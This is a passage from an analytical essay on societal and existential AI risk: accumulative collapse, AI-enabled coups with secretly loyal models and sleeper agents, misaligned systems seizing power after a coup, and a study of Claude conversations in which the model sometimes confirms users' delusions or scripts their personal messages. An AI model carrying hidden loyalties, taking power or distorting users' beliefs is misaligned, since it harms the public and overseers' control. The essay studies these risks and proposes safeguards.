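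Similar agents can also make the same mistake at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and added a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. Nearly all of them took the same road. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching to the other road. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

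### What simulated groups can tell us about real ones

These experiments isolate the effect of organisation well because the same model does the same task alone and in a team, so the difference in results has to come from how the work is arranged. This is enough to refute the assumption that safe agents automatically make a safe team.

These studies are much weaker evidence about companies and governments. The first two compared teams of AI agents with a single AI agent, and neither included a team of people. People in groups also tend to leave responsibility to others, as psychologists have known since experiments on bystanders in the 1960s, so the results can't show that an AI-run hospital would be worse than an ordinary one. The researchers also designed the tasks so that goals would conflict. The short simulations lacked corrections that real institutions have, such as complaints from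 patients, newspaper investigations, the threat of dismissal and years in which the same team can learn from its mistakes. They also left out the rivalries, budgets and political pressures that could make matters worse in real institutions.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulations as stress tests. A simulation could test, for example, how many AI-written submissions a public consultation can take before officials can no longer pick out what matters. The paper warns that simulated citizens inherit the biases of the models behind them, so researchers would have to check the results against real consultations.

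### Can the law keep up?

The obvious objection is that companies and states have always served the public imperfectly, and the law has corrected them. Wells Fargo employees told the *Los Angeles Times* about the quotas in 2013, the city sued in 2015, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Nobody can taste a small amount, and the damage builds up slowly, but American regulators prevent it by requiring tests and records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider a more general version, that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet and will adapt to AI.

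The reply is that these corrections relied on human staff and happened at human speed. If software had opened the accounts at Wells Fargo, no clerk would have felt ashamed enough to call a journalist. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a court can cross-examine an official, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that the reasons an AI system gives are the ones it acted on. A human caseworker handles hundreds of decisions and an AI system can process millions, while appeals and audits are designed for something closer to the caseworker's volume. Requests can also overwhelm regulators' offices. After the 2020 election, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many records requests that staff had to neglect some of their election work, and AI can write such requests with almost no effort from the sender.

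The reply is more convincing about staff than about speed. During the flash crash, a futures exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. People had written that rule in advance, and the software applied it faster than any of them could have. AI systems can also leave better records than people do. Srinivasan and colleagues could check every agent's transcript for signs of neglected responsibility, which no regulator could have done with a bank's staff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want the law to require such records from public institutions that use AI. They doubt that AI can take over the checking entirely, because at some point a person has to understand and trust the system that does it.

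Slow regulation alone would also not be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Critch and Russell mention tobacco and oil as industries that have been very hard to regulate, but even the tobacco companies eventually lost, after decades and millions of deaths. The production web differs because people come to need it to stay alive. In Critch and Russell's best case, a shutdown is followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. Few governments would choose that while the shops were still full.

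Much therefore depends on whether regulators build their tools before that dependence sets in. In the two-firm example, the penalty worked only if the regulator caught more than half the offenders. An agency that catches 80% of offenders today by reading files by hand would catch fewer than 1% if the number of files grew a hundredfold and its method stayed the same.

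## Could many smaller harms add up to collapse?

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a long series of disruptions, each of which society could survive. Together they wear down its resilience, or its ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse, in which the systems people depend on break so badly that nobody can restore them. This is nearly the opposite of Critch's scenario, in which people cannot stop automated companies because the companies never break down.

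Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with the decisive one, in which a single misaligned superintelligence quickly reaches every important system and nothing checks its growing influence. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems cause separate disturbances. Each affects only some parts of society, but the damage grows as the disturbances interact and amplify one another. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

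Collapse also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over a society that keeps running. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) merges the two, and illustrates accumulating disruption with job losses that leave people unable to afford to live. But the two need different evidence, because a society could disempower its people and still have a reliable electricity supply.

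### How a threshold works

Kasirzadeh relies on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance spreads along the links between systems, gets stronger as it goes, and may push the whole into a different state. In a power grid, for example, one station's failure can overload others.

Simple arithmetic shows why the last step can be abrupt. If each failure causes *k* further failures on average, and *k* is below 1, one initial fault leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) failures.

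| Further failures caused by each failure (*k*) | Average total from one initial fault |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit until the system runs out of things to break |

If companies cut back-ups and spare staff for ten years, *k* might rise from 0.5 to 0.95 without anyone noticing, because on most days nothing fails. A single fault would then do ten times as much damage as before.

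So the hypothesis is coherent, but we can't tell from the arithmetic what *k* is for a real society, or whether it is rising. Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating the thresholds to later work and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

### The world of 2040

Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, when five kinds of harm have been building up:

- **Manipulation.** AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as they respond, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
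- **Insecurity.** Criminals turn household devices into botnets that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens, and people struggle to tell genuine messages from forgeries.
- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic disruption.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
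- **Infringed rights.** AI systems collect personal data constantly and single people out for discriminatory scrutiny.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that by this point irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

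The support for this chain gets thinner towards the end.

| Link | What supports it | What the scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the five harms | Early cases, such as spyware scandals in Greece and Poland and the use of AI to design toxic compounds | All five get much worse by 2040 |
| The harms reinforce one another | Plausible loops, such as surveillance that provokes resistance and then more surveillance | Little pushes the other way |
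| The blackout disrupts everything else | Research on cascades in power grids and other networks | Back-ups fail on three continents at once |
| Disorder leads to wars | The suggestion that some leaders would be desperate or opportunistic | Too few governments hold back |
| Nobody recovers | The close connections between modern societies | People cannot rebuild anywhere |

The story's trigger is also too large. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock would be enough to cause collapse, but the story uses a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. That would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story does little to show that the accumulated harms made the difference. A bad storm or a faulty software update would have tested the idea better.

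### The flash crash of 2010

Real cascades do begin with ordinary events. Two US regulators reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in a joint report that September. A large investment fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought some of these and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster.

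The fall spread from futures to shares. As prices became implausible, many firms' programs stopped trading, which left few buyers. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny. After the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, buyers began to return, and most prices had recovered within about half an hour.

This supports the first part of Kasirzadeh's argument. Different firms' programs, which nobody had designed to work together, produced a result none of the firms wanted. The programs were also much simpler than the AI systems of 2026.

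But the market could recover because the crash destroyed no factories and killed nobody, and the companies were worth about as much at three o'clock as at two. Traders could see that a penny was the wrong price. The exchanges had records of every transaction, so they could cancel more than 20,000 of the most absurd ones. Regulators then introduced trading halts for individual shares, which left the market better protected than before.

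A long blackout would be harder to undo than the 2010 flash crash because it could kill hospital patients, whereas exchanges were able to cancel some of the trades made during the crash. Kasirzadeh expects that advanced trading systems could cause cascades that go beyond flash crashes. They might, but the response to the 2010 crash also shows that people can learn from a cascade how to stop later ones.

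### The PHP flaws and the November outages

Two more recent episodes tested modern life's dependence on the same few systems. Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers had suspected a flaw in PHP in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it. Researchers including the security company Calif found a way with the help of OpenAI's models. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run programs on a website's server without logging in.

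The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, published its fixes on 21 October 2026, after a months-long effort to get them to the largest web hosts first. Details reportedly leaked early, but Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the secrecy largely held, and the first wave of mass break-ins he had expected never came. Some targeted attacks still succeeded. Hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

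Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because a small danger and a good defence would both have produced it. Whittaker thinks the defence worked but that luck helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He also notes that reports of bugs in PHP are increasing while the number of contributors has stayed about the same, which fits the accumulative hypothesis rather well. If AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, unfixed flaws will pile up.

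The second episode was a run of failures in November, which Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe:

| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace software, worldwide | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | US air traffic, for more than four hours | A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
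| 16 November | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, or patching after the PHP alert |

No evidence tied any of these outages to a cyberattack, by AI or otherwise. The US government and the companies said there was no sign that the failures were connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has linked it to the outages.

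The NSA's outage is the only one with a reported connection to AI. The agency spoke of routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching prompted by the PHP alert. If he is right, AI helped find a flaw, people hurried to repair it, and the repair broke something else, which is a small example of harm spreading from one system to another.

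Several important systems failed within a week in November, but none of the failures is known to have set off the others, and most lasted hours. That is mildly reassuring as a test of the whole hypothesis. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which Kasirzadeh cites, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues explain that systems close to a tipping point tend to recover more slowly from small shocks. If faults like these began to take weeks to repair instead of hours, that would be much better evidence that harms are accumulating than the number of outages in any one month.

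### Jedlička's critique: where are the people?

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose disruptions add 10 units of damage to a society each year, and people repair half of the outstanding damage before the next year's arrives. The damage climbs towards 20 units but never exceeds it. If people repair only a tenth each year, it climbs towards 100. A society that collapses at 50 units would therefore survive at the faster rate of repair, but collapse in the seventh year at the slower one.

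Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe scenarios with plenty of feedback that makes harm worse, but little that slows or reverses it. He thinks this is because they treat technology as the main cause of events and the public as passive. In his view, people who lost their jobs, privacy and influence would organise, strike, vote and perhaps revolt, and AI might then develop very differently.

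People who expect AI to transform society may react well before it does, without waiting for harm to happen. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail all withdraw their money and so make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide collapse less likely.

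The charge is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for local recoveries and her scenario includes protests and riots. But the protests only add to the chaos, and nobody wins a reform. Jedlička is right that this is a large omission. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

His historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Resistance is common, but it doesn't always correct the problem. He adds that the workers AI threatens are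 often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and points to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

### Does a backlash prevent collapse or cause it?

Some resistance has already begun. Besides the writers' strike, Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by feeding them bad training data. He thinks the protests are still too small to halt the spread of AI but may grow, particularly if they combine with other grievances such as surveillance.

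This is hard to reconcile with a public that watches passively until it is too late. However, opposition to AI does not necessarily repair what AI has weakened. A town could vote against a data centre while its bank and hospital came to depend on AI that runs in another state, and the developer could try to build in the next town. Such a vote might slow construction, but it would not fix old software or keep trained people available in case the automated systems fail.

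A backlash could also make things worse. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", whom AI has pushed aside. Crushing a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, while a successful revolt might provoke a counter-revolution. Radicals who sabotaged a data centre could cut off a hospital that relied on it, which is the sort of shock that Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on.

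Much probably depends on whether peaceful opposition works. People who can win a vote and see the result respected have less reason to turn to sabotage. If companies or higher levels of government override them, anger that could have led to corrections may cause more damage instead. Jedlička's critique therefore makes a smooth slide into collapse seem less likely, but it doesn't rule out a violent one. He himself warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often corrected their mistakes in using technology, but that doesn't guarantee they will do so with AI.

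### From severe damage to permanent loss

The last step is the hardest to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere.

Global connections explain why damage could reach everyone, but not why it would last. The connections that spread COVID-19 also helped scientists share the virus's genome and develop vaccines within a year. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

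A point from Sienicki and Sienicki gives her a better reply. The institutions and infrastructure that prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people need to recover from it, so damage to them would make a catastrophe both more likely and harder to recover from. In the formula from the first section, the catastrophe route contributes *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding a permanent loss after one. Suppose years of accumulated harm raise *p* from 10% to 20% and lower *Q* from 95% to 80%. The contribution rises from 0.5% to 4%, eight times as much, although a catastrophe is only twice as likely.

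These numbers are invented, and they don't show why the survivors could never rebuild. People in many countries would still have books, tools, seeds and some working machinery. In this scenario, only war might keep destroying what they built, and wars end. A war could kill everyone before any recovery began, but then the argument that humanity would go extinct would depend mainly on the weapons.

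One can accept that harms accumulate without accepting that they would end in collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats accumulative risk as a separate problem that deserves sustained attention alongside existential risk. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential. This version has much better support and is enough to justify her main proposal, a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share data on how the harms combine.

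Severe disorder might more plausibly have permanent effects through the way it ended. After months of blackouts and riots, people might give sweeping powers to whoever restored the electricity, and then be unable to take them back.

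## Could a few people use AI to take lasting control?

Anyone who seized power in such a crisis today would still need many people to obey. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove that need. In their main scenarios, the danger is that AI systems obey the wrong person, most likely the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military leader. They have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They say this was far beyond what AI could do at the time.

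### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

A ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A refusal can matter even if someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official fired the prosecutor that evening, but the uproar helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

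Plotters also have to convince people that they will win. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, explains that scholars model coups as coordination problems. Each officer wants to be on the winning side, so what he does depends on what he expects the others to do. In established democracies, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and coups are very rare.

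AI might make it easier to seize power because copies of one model would probably all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose a plotter needs 20 human commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If copies of one AI model controlled all 20 units instead, and that model had a 90% chance of following the order, the plotter's chance would be close to 90%.

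Real commanders influence one another, so the 12% is only a rough guide. Using the same model in every unit could also protect the public, because every unit would refuse such orders if developers had trained the model to refuse them reliably. The outcome would depend on one decision developers make when they train the model, instead of thousands of separate decisions in barracks and offices.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

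Forethought describes three ways that decision could go wrong. In the simplest, AI systems are openly loyal to one person. During a tense stand-off, for example, an army might hurry to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first. He may not be planning a coup at the time. If he later attempted one, he wouldn't need an army made up entirely of robots, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of it. Afterwards, he could even replace the people who had helped him.

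AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company's chief executive might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and an army might eventually buy systems that had it. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These experiments show that a model can hide something from its testers, but not that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of development and an army's inspections.

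The third danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, any of whom could have objected or talked. A small group with superhuman AI might develop weapons with almost no staff. It might also seek power through politics, using the AI to write propaganda and find loopholes in a constitution.

The danger depends on how far ahead the group is. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind might trail by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. If progress speeds up much less than that, exclusive access gives the group a much smaller advantage.

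### The intelligence curse

Power could also end up with a few people without anyone planning it. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a company that can replace a junior employee with an AI system costing $10,000 a year. The company stops hiring juniors, then lays off the ones it has, then their managers. Once companies and governments earn their money from AI, they have as little reason to invest in people as a rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil.

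This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Drago and Laine say more about who would gain power and why they would keep it. Today, rich people struggle to turn money into talent. An investor has to find the few founders worth backing, and a brilliant mathematician may not want the job at any price. But anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies of an AI researcher as they liked. People with capital could then buy all the talent they wanted, so people with only talent would have nothing to sell. Drago and Laine imagine future children explaining a family's power by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

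As a warning sign that anyone can check, they suggest the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and other large firms. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. If the share rose to a level like the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets, the curse would be taking hold.

The argument that incentives would favour the owners of capital is fairly strong, but the claim that the hierarchy would then freeze is weaker. Owners compete with one another and make bad investments, and ten thousand rich families with conflicting interests are not a small group in control. Drago and Laine also think politics may be one of the careers AI affects least, because most people probably want human politicians. If so, voters could still elect someone who promised to tax the families.

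Elections might not be enough to prevent this, however. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which people keep voting, and choose whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear about both. Unlike a coup, which happens at a known time, has an identifiable culprit and usually breaks a law, this scenario may include no moment when a judge or a general could refuse to go along.

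The two routes can also reinforce each other. Hadshar points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that great wealth makes it easier to seize power, and power makes it easier to get rich. Drago and Laine are less sure that AI makes coups more likely. With AI, a coup would need fewer people to cooperate, but software can restrict who gives orders to an army more tightly than custom does.

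### What could make such rule permanent?

By the definition in the first section, a dictatorship is an existential threat only if people can never recover from it. Every dictatorship so far has ended or could still end.

| How dictatorships have ended | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975 | AI could go on enforcing his rules, or medicine could keep him alive |
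| Insiders turn on him | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | He might no longer need officers |
| The public revolts | Romania's army changed sides during the 1989 revolution | Loyal machines would not change sides |
| Another state defeats him | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | His country might be too far ahead to defeat |

The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups by insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Insiders are also the people whom loyal AI could most directly replace.

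Removing insiders would still not make a regime permanent. Suppose that each year a dictatorship has a 3% chance of falling to insiders, 1% to a revolt, 0.5% to a foreign enemy and 0.5% through the ruler's death. Its total chance of falling is 5% a year, so it would last 20 years on average. If AI eliminated the danger from insiders and revolts, the yearly chance would drop to 1%, and the regime would last 100 years on average. A century of dictatorship would be terrible, but people could still have a future after it. To last a million years on average, the regime would have to reduce its yearly chance of falling to one in a million, which would require eliminating almost all the risk from all four causes.

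In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines rulers who write a constitution, train an AI system to enforce it and store copies in several places. As newer systems learn and change, the original system can check that they still follow the text. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant. Death has so far prevented any set of rulers from lasting, but such a system would not die. He is "not very confident" that any of this will happen, but thinks it is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

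One of MacAskill's readers objected that several such systems with conflicting values might fight or compete for ever, leaving the future no more fixed than evolution is. MacAskill partly answers this in his article by suggesting that defence might become so much easier than attack that each power keeps what it has. Neither has much evidence, but the objection does show that a permanent regime needs to have either no rivals or rivals who can never defeat it.

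Lasting control of the world would require far more than control of one government. 80,000 Hours notes that no country today earns much more than a quarter of the world's income, that no company earns even 1%, and that no single institution makes all the important decisions. Forethought replies that very fast AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over the rest, so whoever took power there in a coup might eventually rule everyone. The argument that such a coup is an existential threat therefore also depends on the country having a large and lasting lead in AI.

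The ruler's AI systems would also have to stay loyal for as long as the regime lasted. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about the report, argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to rely on AI and could hardly use people to monitor it. Forethought accepts that the systems might turn on the leader after a successful coup. That would end his rule without returning power to other people.

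Everyone living under a permanent ruler would be betting on the character of someone who had been willing to take over the world. Some people think such a ruler need not be a disaster. Many dictators are cruel because they fear losing power, and one with nothing to fear might be generous, especially if it cost him only a tiny fraction of his wealth. On Greaves's measure, a kind and wise ruler might not count as a catastrophe.

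### Would rivals, laws or open models prevent it?

Competition among AI developers is a good reason to doubt that a few people could take lasting control. In late 2026 several American companies have models of similar strength, and the best open Chinese models are some months behind. Forethought itself lists evidence that leads may be short. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls by about two thirds a year, so others can often copy a leading model within a year or two. Forethought still expects the number of leading developers to shrink, because the most advanced models are getting more expensive, automated research could extend a lead, and governments may merge projects for security.

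Rival companies are also better protection against an ambitious executive than against an ambitious president, because an executive has to get ahead of his competitors, while a president might be able to give orders to all the companies. In that case, foreign governments could be the main check. They could stop a coup in one country from deciding the world's future, though they would not necessarily be able to help that country's citizens.

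Coups are already illegal nearly everywhere, but according to *Extreme power concentration*, democracies prevent them mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the many officials who can say no. All of these safeguards depend on a plotter needing other people's help. A law against firing on protesters might do little to restrain a robot that nobody had trained to obey it.

Training AI to follow the law is therefore an obvious remedy, but someone has to decide what the law means in unclear cases. Forethought considers training systems to defer to a committee or a court, but notes that the committee could then stage a coup itself. If a supreme court declared today that it held all the powers of government, soldiers and officials would ignore it, whereas a perfectly deferential AI would obey. Forethought's best suggestion is to search for as many strange cases as possible in advance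 and test how the systems behave in them.

Open models, which anyone can download, would prevent a few people from being the only ones with good AI advice. They would do less to even out how many copies of a model different users can run. A citizen with a laptop might run one copy while her government ran ten million copies of the same model, because running AI on a large scale requires chips and data centres that a small group of companies supplies.

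### Safeguards

Forethought's main proposals match its three dangers fairly closely.

| Danger | Proposed safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forces loyal to one person | Divide command among many officers, or require several approvals; train systems to refuse illegal orders; give people a separate off-switch | In a crisis, an army may skip the checks |
| Secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models, training data and code; buy military AI from several suppliers | The leading company may be better at hiding loyalties than auditors are at finding them |
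| Exclusive access | Share strong systems with staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties; record how executives use them | Sharing the most dangerous abilities may help terrorists and foreign spies |

The difficulty with sharing is greater for some capabilities than for others. Forethought would give most people access to AI that is good at political strategy, give hacking tools first to those who protect important systems, and keep weapons research secret but have several government bodies oversee it. It also opposes merging the leading companies into one national project unless other dangers make this necessary. A single project might be safer from spies and have less reason to rush, but nobody outside it would know enough to check it.

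Most of these measures apply old constitutional devices, such as divided command and independent inspection, to AI. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) likewise favours adapting existing liberal institutions over inventing radical new ones. A powerful leader may abolish these safeguards, but Forethought answers that some, such as the terms of a contract with a supplier, take more than one party to change. It also suspects that many people who would seize power if given an easy chance would not work for years to create one. This seems plausible, and it means that imperfect safeguards could still prevent many coups, though they would be least effective against the few people who are determined to seize power.

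Safeguards against coups also do little about the intelligence curse, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that US agencies publish lists of the AI they use in decisions, and that a named official review any decision that could change someone's life. This would at least show voters where power had gone. Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by protecting the world against AI disasters, so that governments have less reason to centralise control, and by building AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. By their own account, though, companies replace workers because it is profitable. Someone would have to make the alternative more profitable, most likely a government that still needs its voters.

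## Are people already handing over control?

People are already handing work and some decisions to AI systems. Whether they are losing control depends on what happens when they disagree with a system or want to stop using it. A doctor whose hospital has an AI system that reads scans is merely using it if she could read them just as well herself. She relies on it if she would do worse without it, or has stopped checking its answers. She has lost control if the hospital acts on the system's reading regardless of what she thinks. Even that would be far from a whole society being permanently disempowered.

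### Counting who can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure this kind of loss. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members that can settle the outcome whatever the others want. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

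In a committee of five that needs three votes to decide anything, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to them as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When an AI takes one of the five seats on a committee that decides by majority vote, people lose six of the ten three-member majorities they could form on their own. With two AI members, the three remaining people can still decide anything, provided they all agree. With three, people can no longer pass a motion by themselves, and the AI members can outvote them.

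Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. They describe two other routes. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee abolished two seats and decided by two votes out of three, every coalition would still be human, but two people could make decisions that used to require three.

The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people choose from. Suppose five people have to hire one of three candidates. Two rank them Anna, Ben, Carla, two rank them Ben, Carla, Anna, and one ranks them Carla, Anna, Ben. In head-to-head votes, Anna beats Ben by 3 to 2, Ben beats Carla by 4 to 1, and Carla beats Anna by 3 to 2. If an AI system draws up a shortlist of two, it can make any of the three win by choosing whom to leave out. The AI never votes, and all ten possible three-person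 majorities are still made up of humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three routes because people don't know about the options they never see.

Counting seats can mislead in another way. If the two AI members in the third row of the table always voted as the human chair told them to, she would have three votes and could decide everything alone. The table would still show people as having a coalition of their own. The committee's problem would be the concentration of power in one person, who gained it through the AI systems.

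In the model, the erosion of agency ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator or an AI system would fit this description. In a sense, a jury that must be unanimous would too, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. The number of coalitions therefore means little unless we also know their size and members.

Even three AI members out of five would not mean that people had lost power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have at a given time, which they score from 0 to 1, from the probability that people will keep or regain it. The table covers only current influence. If a city council appointed the committee and could dismiss its AI members next year, people would have little influence in it but could easily recover it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why recovery might fail on a larger scale: AI systems in charge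 might not return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from thousands of institutions might be too expensive. These risks are reasons to watch for a point of no return, though nobody has yet measured how close it is.

### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of how people defer to AI looks at individuals rather than committees. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and his colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three dangers:

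- **Distorted beliefs.** In a severe case, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Delegated value judgements.** The user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong, and in a severe case trusts nobody else's moral guidance.
- **Delegated actions.** The user asks what to do or say in important personal matters and follows the answer. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had scripted word for word, then came back for the next one.

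These ratings measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had acted on Claude's advice in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

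The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Small percentages can also mean many people. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain it. New models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for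 users to complain about, leaving these cases as a larger share of the sample. The data can't separate these explanations.

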